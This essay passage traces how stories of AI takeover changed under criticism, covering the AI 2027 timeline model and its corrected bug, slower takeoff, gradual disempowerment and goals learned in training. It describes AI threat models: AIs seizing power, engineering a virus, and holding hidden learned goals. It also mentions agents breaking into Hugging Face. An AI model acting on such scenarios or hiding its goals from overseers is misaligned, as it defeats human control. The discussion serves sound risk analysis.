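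Extinction stories may also persuade people less than either side assumes. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about existential risk have not produced lasting public action, and that concern rises more when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. They tested messages on 1,063 people. Several of the researchers work for organisations that want the public to act on AI, so they had a practical reason to find out which messages work.

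### Earlier predictions of doom

Critics often place AI takeover in a long line of technological apocalypses that never came. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* dates the first popular prediction of this kind to the years after the First World War, when writers across the West expected ever more powerful weapons to destroy civilisation. Later generations expected the same of nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming. Because civilisation has survived, Palladium concludes that "the demand for techno-apocalypses is much greater than the supply", though it grants that each prediction has its own reasoning and should be evaluated separately.

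The predictions on this list failed in different ways, and some could still come true. The biologist Paul Ehrlich was wrong when he predicted in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s whatever anyone did. The interwar writers who feared the bombing of cities were right that it would happen, but overestimated its effects. Nuclear war remains possible, and fear of it may have helped prevent it. Many of these warnings were also conditional. In a 1932 book that Palladium quotes, T. A. Rickard asked whether people would mend their ways in time, rather than predicting that they would not.

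The list contains few information technologies. According to Georgia Tech, Mueller has studied policy on such technologies for four decades and had never before seen one treated as a harbinger of doom. The millennium bug seems to be an exception, since some people expected it to bring down civilisation on 1 January 2000. But if he is roughly right, critics have to take their examples of failed predictions from weapons, food and energy, none of which might itself act to prevent people from correcting a mistake.

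Past predictions of extinction are also hard to learn from, because only survivors can count them. Imagine 1,000 planets like ours, on each of which people develop ten technologies that they fear will wipe them out. If each technology has a 1 per cent chance of doing so, about 904 planets survive all ten. If each has a 20 per cent chance, about 107 do. In both cases, historians on every surviving planet find that all ten predictions failed.

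Some philosophers think the historians can learn nothing from the record, because they could not have observed a different one. Others think the historians' survival is evidence of low risk, because it was over eight times as likely if the risks were small. John Leslie's example of a firing squad supports the second view. A prisoner who finds himself alive after 50 marksmen have fired at him should suspect that they meant to miss, even though he could not have observed anything if they had killed him.

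This puzzle doesn't arise for most of the failed predictions, because they were about famine, war or the collapse of civilisation, which would have left survivors to record them. Their failure is fair evidence that popular alarm about technology is usually exaggerated, and a good reason to distrust someone who fears AI mainly because everyone else seems to. It has much less bearing on arguments about how training shapes an AI's goals, because none of the earlier predictions relied on such arguments.

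## Which objections changed the stories

Takeover stories have changed since the 2000s, often in ways critics had asked for. Their takeoffs are slower, they rely less on weapons nobody has built, and their AIs pick up goals in training rather than from a programmer. The objections didn't necessarily cause these changes. New evidence may have persuaded the author, or someone else may have written the later story. A change should be credited to an objection only if the author says so, or if it came soon after the objection and addresses it.

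By that standard, the best-documented case is a dispute over about 300 lines of computer code.

### The curve that reached infinity

In June 2025 titotal, the physicist who had looked into "diamondoid bacteria", published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. It criticises the model behind the AI 2027 team's forecast of a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do everything a leading company's best programmer can, but much faster and more cheaply. One version of the model extends METR's measurements of *time horizon*. An AI has an 80 per cent time horizon of one hour if it succeeds at 80 per cent of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

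The forecasters gave about 40 per cent of the probability to a curve that rises faster than an exponential one. On this curve, the horizon starts at 15 minutes in 2025 and first takes 4.5 months to double. Each later doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, so *n* doublings take

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9<sup>2</sup> + … + 0.9<sup>*n*−1</sup>) = 45 × (1 − 0.9<sup>*n*</sup>) months.

However large *n* is, the total never exceeds 45 months.

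| Doublings | Months since the start | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 15 minutes |
| 10 | 29 | About six weeks of full-time work |
| 20 | 40 | About 130 years of full-time work |
| 30 | 43 | About 130,000 years of full-time work |
| No limit | 45 | Infinite |

The full model reaches these horizons even sooner, because it also assumes that AI speeds up AI research. titotal put the year 2030 into the formula and got a complex number, which makes no sense as a length of time.

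The 45 months don't depend on how capable AI is at the start. With the same settings, an AI that could manage only 15-nanosecond tasks would need about 44 months to reach 15-minute tasks, and one more month to reach tasks of infinite length. A Reddit user tried this starting point in the full simulation, which also includes slower curves. The median date for a superhuman coder moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still mid-2026.

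The forecasters replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because the difficulty of doubling should depend on how capable the AI already is. That answers the nanosecond test, but the test also shows that the forecast depends heavily on the 10 per cent figure, which the forecasters had barely justified and had at first treated as certain. If each doubling took 5 per cent less time than the one before, instead of 10, the limit would be 90 months.

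The data could not settle the matter either. titotal fitted two curves, each with three parameters, to METR's 11 data points, and both matched the points about equally well. By 2030, the time horizon was infinite on one curve and a few months on the other.

### A bug worth nine months

titotal also ran the model backwards. With one forecaster's settings, it implied that AI research in 2022 went at about 0.6 times the speed it would have had without any help from AI. The same forecaster had estimated that AI tools made one part of the research 3 to 30 per cent faster.

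The forecasters traced the contradiction to a bug. Their model started with AI making research 1.1 times as fast and ended, when the superhuman coder arrived, at 8.5 times. For the halfway point, the code took the geometric mean of these two numbers:

√(1.1 × 8.5) ≈ 3.06.

They had meant to average only the extra speed, 0.1 and 7.5, and then add the 1 back:

1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) ≈ 1.87.

Because of a bug, the published model had AI tripling the speed of research at a stage when its makers thought AI would not quite double it. Fixing the bug made the median date for a superhuman coder nine months later.

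The forecasters gave a full answer in December 2025, in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. They had paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each for their corrections. Together, the fixes, including a few of the forecasters' own, moved the median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029 with Lifland's settings. The chance of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 to about 30 per cent. The bug titotal found accounts for nine of the 27 months. The forecasters also conceded that a graph they had shared widely did not come from the model, and they found a separate bug in the code that drew it.

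They kept the disputed curve, though, and now think they should have given it more weight. By their definition, an AI that beats humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which an exponential curve never reaches. This is a reasonable argument that the trend must bend upwards at some point if such an AI is possible. It gives little indication of when or how sharply the trend would bend, and Lifland relies on his own experience of how much harder a four-month coding project is than a one-month one to estimate that.

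titotal drew a wider conclusion, that nobody should base life decisions on models like this. Lifland answered that people can't avoid guessing. Someone who spends three years at law school is betting that AI won't make the degree worthless, whether or not they put a number on it. A third blogger, in *The practical value of flawed models*, admired titotal's technical work but found the philosophical conclusions overconfident. Both sides recommend plans that would still make sense if the forecast turned out to be badly wrong.

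### What moved the dates

At the end of 2025 the team replaced the model. With median settings, the new one puts the superhuman coder in December 2031, and the old one, using the steep curve, had put it in January 2027. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) divides the five-year difference roughly as follows:

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before the superhuman coder arrives | 2 years |
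| Experiments need computing power, which the old model ignored | 1 year |
| Companies' computing power and staff grow more slowly | 1 year |
| Revised estimates, mostly about time horizons | 1 year |

titotal's bug is part of the first row. So is a mistake the team found later, which was to ignore that software improvements get harder to find. Slower growth in measured time horizons accounts for only about 0.6 of a year. Most of the shift therefore came from the forecasters' rethinking their own assumptions. They say that titotal's comments also influenced the new model in less direct ways, which nobody can measure.

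The forecasters also give personal estimates, in which they adjust the model's output by judgement. In January 2026 several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had postponed the end of humanity. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) objects that the newspapers compared his old most likely year with a new median, and lists the medians for AGI since 2018. Some of the early medians are reconstructed from other forecasts.

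| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | Unknown |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (*AI 2027* published) | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Lifland moved his median from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025. He attributes the change to corrections to the model, which came from an objection, and to new evidence from METR's trial, in which AI tools slowed programmers down. When Kokotajlo moved his median to the end of 2029 that August, he mentioned a conversation with the researcher Ryan Greenblatt.

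The table also weakens the complaint that doomsayers "just move the timeline" whenever they are wrong. Kokotajlo first brought his median forward by about four decades and then pushed it back by three years, and the team corrected its model well before any of the disputed dates had passed. The forecast dates have since moved closer again. In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the team's timelines slightly more.

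The plot hardly changed. At the end of 2025 Kokotajlo still expected "basically the same sequence of events", perhaps a year or two later and with a smaller lead for any one company. The critique by titotal corrected the dates and didn't address whether AIs would want to take over. The correction made the forecast easier to test, because the new model is public and anyone can change its settings and see how the results change, though later dates also mean a longer wait to find out whether the forecast was right.

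### From hours to years

In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky expected an AI to get far ahead of everyone else within weeks or hours. Hanson thought this unlikely because progress usually comes from many small innovations, which spread before one project can get far ahead.

Ten years later, in *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Christiano argued that takeoff would be slower. He wrote that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, people will have built slightly worse ones that are already transforming the economy. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19 per cent a year, compared with about 3 per cent now, so even his slow takeoff would be faster than the world economy has ever grown.

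This apparent concession to Hanson came from other people who had started writing the stories, not from Yudkowsky, who had argued with him. Critics hadn't changed Yudkowsky's mind. He was still arguing against Christiano in 2021, and Sable still makes a sudden leap in 2025.

In AI 2027, superintelligence arrives less than a year after the superhuman coder. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the story, now has a slower median forecast. Lifland gives a 30 per cent chance that getting from an automated coder to superintelligence takes under a year, and a 60 per cent chance that it takes under three. The forecast slowed because the team changed its method for estimating how quickly AIs improve at choosing which research to pursue. In the old model, each doubling of the speedup from AI took about 0.7 times as long as the last, so progress kept accelerating. In the new model's median case, better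 judgement about research would not sustain that acceleration by itself, because each doubling would take 1.2 times as long as the last. The team mentions Christiano and Yudkowsky only in passing, as examples of earlier arguments without a detailed model.

A slower takeoff is easier to test than a leap that takes a weekend, which gives no basis for predicting what happens in the weeks before it. Christiano's version requires several years of extraordinary growth before the dangerous period, and people would notice if that growth failed to appear. His version would also be wrong if a superintelligence came before the growth.

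### From one AI to many

In Bostrom's story, a single AI outwits everyone. By 2019 Christiano was describing a world in which humans gradually lose control without a coup. *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, turned this kind of story into a general theory.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of economies, governments and cultures without any AI plotting against them, or even being much cleverer than a person. These systems work for people partly because they have always needed people. A government that depends on its citizens for taxes and soldiers has to keep them reasonably content. States that live off oil need their citizens less, and often treat them worse. If AI did most of the work and generated most of the revenue, every government would be in a similar position. People could still vote, but they would have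 less bargaining power, and companies that no longer needed workers or human customers could use their wealth to influence the law.

This story avoids the objections about godlike competence and the urge to dominate. But Kulveit and colleagues present it as a neglected danger alongside sudden takeover, not as a replacement that critics forced on them, and people still tell the older story. A different objection applies to this one: if each AI faithfully served its owner, the owners could ask their AIs to warn them and help them keep control. The reply is that owners who slowed down to do this would lose out to competitors. That may be true, but it is a claim about markets and politics, and states have sometimes restrained competition when enough people wanted them to.

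The change makes the story easier to observe, because researchers can track workers' share of national income, or how much tax comes from wages, without waiting for a superintelligence. It also makes the story harder to refute, because without a date or threshold the theory is compatible with almost any statistic. A fall in workers' share would also fit ordinary automation in which people stay in charge, and a rise could mean only that the process had not started.

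### From nanotechnology to a virus

Yudkowsky suggested in 2008 that an AI could get nanotechnology by ordering custom proteins over the internet. In *AGI Ruin* (2022) he described much the same route, with an unwitting human mixing the proteins, and treated it as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do. In 2023 titotal published an investigation of "diamondoid bacteria". In the 2025 book, Sable spreads a virus.

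Given the timing, titotal's criticism may have influenced this plot too, but Yudkowsky and Soares do not seem to have said so. The plots could also differ because the texts describe different stages, since the AI in the 2022 text is already superintelligent and Sable isn't when it releases the virus. Yudkowsky and Soares may also have chosen a virus because they were writing for the general public, and most readers have lived through a pandemic.

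Others had dropped the exotic technology earlier. Karnofsky argued in 2022, before titotal's investigation, that sheer numbers of AIs might be enough. *AI 2027* relies on biological weapons and drones, although its authors' joint essay with Narayanan and Kapoor still lists "nanofactories" among the things AI might bring within a decade.

A story about a virus is easier to check than one about a machine nobody has made, because biologists know a good deal about what viruses can do. But the broader thesis is no easier to test, because someone defending it could still replace the virus with another weapon.

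### From programmed goals to learned ones

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined a factory AI whose programmers give it the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. Pinker and LeCun asked who would be foolish enough to do that. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, nobody gives the AI, Sable, such a goal. Its makers train it to solve problems, and it ends up with different goals.

The theory behind this version dates mainly from 2019, when Evan Hubinger and colleagues published *Risks from Learned Optimization*. The paper pointed out that training might produce a system that pursues an objective of its own, which need not match the one its developers trained it on. Yudkowsky has since said that he always meant the paperclip-maker to be an AI whose makers had lost control over its goals altogether, not a machine obeying a foolish order. On his account the story changed much less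 than it seems to have, though in Bostrom's better-known version programmers did choose the goal.

The new version addresses Pinker's and LeCun's objections, but the story more likely changed because deep learning succeeded. By 2019 it was clear that developers of the most capable systems were not writing goals into them line by line, so a story about a badly written goal no longer described how people built AI.

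In one way this made the claim much easier to test. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues described an agent they had trained on a simple video game, with a reward for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. It had learned to go right, and it still jumped over obstacles competently. Hubinger and colleagues had said that training could go wrong like this, so by Lakatos's test the result counted somewhat in their theory's favour, although Langosco and colleagues had designed the game to bring the fault out.

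In another way, the claim became harder to refute. Unlike a goal that a programmer has written down, which anyone can read, a learned goal is hidden in billions of numbers. A defender can therefore always suppose that a well-behaved model has a different goal from the one its behavior suggests.

### What the two camps agree on

In November 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen of the AI 2027 team joined Narayanan and Kapoor to list eleven points of agreement in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini wrote the first draft. Some of the group had spent two days at a workshop that July looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and found none.

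They agree that AI will be a normal technology until there is "strong AGI", meaning systems that learn, adapt and work on their own at least as well as the best humans. They also agree that strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal. They expect AI to match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks soon, but would not be very surprised if it still could not reliably book a flight in 2029. All five consider alignment unsolved. They want people to treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, keep today's systems away from autonomous control of anything critical, and watch for a secret "intelligence explosion" inside a company.

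None of this shows that one side persuaded the other. The AI 2027 authors' median forecasts had moved later since publication, but the essay attributes that to events and to improvements in their model, and the early chapters of *AI 2027* already described AI as a fairly ordinary product. The two sides still disagree about the longer term. AI Futures Project calls this disagreement "paradigmatic", because the team expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years and thinks this would make present limits irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI's improvement will need slow feedback from the real world. They explain in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, why a middle ground between the two views is hard to find.

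The essay is useful for testing mainly because Narayanan and Kapoor say what would count against their view. If somebody developed and deployed strong AGI within a decade, their view would have failed or stopped being useful, though they allow that their framework might still apply if strong AGI came gradually. They also grant that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

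For the next few years, though, the two sides' forecasts are so similar that events will seldom favour one over the other. All five expected, for example, that in early 2029 AIs would still not be able to "independently discover new science". If mathematicians confirm the Navier–Stokes proof that Alexander attributes to an unreleased OpenAI model, both sides may have been too cautious, provided mathematics counts as science and the model worked without much help.

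### What the sceptics took back

Pinker's open letter of September 2026 is the most notable recent example of a sceptic revising his views. According to ITHome, he admits underestimating both how capable language models would become and how reckless companies would be. The second admission matters more for his argument, because his claim that the doom scenarios refute themselves depends partly on companies acting sensibly.

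Pinker has not changed his conclusion about the scenarios. It is unclear what prompted the admissions, because the letter answered Alexander's challenge but also came two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

Other doubters have become more worried about AI. Karnofsky proposed in 2012 that developers build tools rather than agents. In 2016 he wrote that he had changed his mind about how much AI risk mattered, partly through discussions with people who took it seriously. Hinton said in 2023 that he no longer expected AI to take 30 to 50 years or more to overtake people. Bengio began warning of catastrophe the same year. The new language models seem to have influenced Hinton and Bengio more than any argument about takeover, since most of the arguments were already years old.

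titotal has less to take back, having declined to offer a rival forecast. The critique does express confidence that AI will not improve itself explosively through software alone, but says that turning such beliefs into yearly predictions would only encourage overconfidence. That is a defensible choice, and it means that nobody can grade titotal as titotal graded *AI 2027*.

### The objections that changed nothing

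Several of the best-known objections have not visibly changed the stories. Pinker's point that intelligence doesn't bring an urge to dominate changed nothing because Bostrom and Yudkowsky already agreed with it. The charge that the stories are science fiction gave authors nothing specific to correct. Yudkowsky and Soares have not directly answered Barnett and colleagues' complaint about testability. Kokotajlo has not changed the sequence of events he expects in response to Marcus's multiplication of eight small probabilities.

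The objections that led to corrections were narrow, and the work they addressed had been published in enough detail for a critic to find the mistake. titotal could run the AI 2027 model backwards because its code was public, but nobody can test the story of Sable this way.

The next table lists the main changes.

| Objection | Before | After | Who credits what |
|---|---|---|---|
| The timeline model contains errors (titotal and Johnson, 2025) | Superhuman coder by August 2027 (median) | November 2029 | The forecasters credit titotal's bug with nine of the 27 months |
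| No project will leap far ahead (Hanson, 2008) | Weeks or hours | Years of visible acceleration | Christiano was a new author; the AI 2027 team credits a better model |
| No single AI could outwit everyone | One AI seizes power | Many systems displace people gradually | Kulveit and colleagues add a second danger and keep the first |
| Nanotechnology is far off (titotal, 2023) | "Diamondoid bacteria" | An engineered virus | No known credit, and Sable is a weaker AI |
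| Nobody would program such a goal (Pinker, LeCun) | A goal written by programmers | Drives learned in training | Deep learning is the likelier cause |
| Sceptics underrate AI and overrate companies' caution (Alexander and others) | Pinker expected weaker models and more careful companies | He admits both mistakes | Unclear: the admission followed both Alexander's challenge and the Hugging Face attack |
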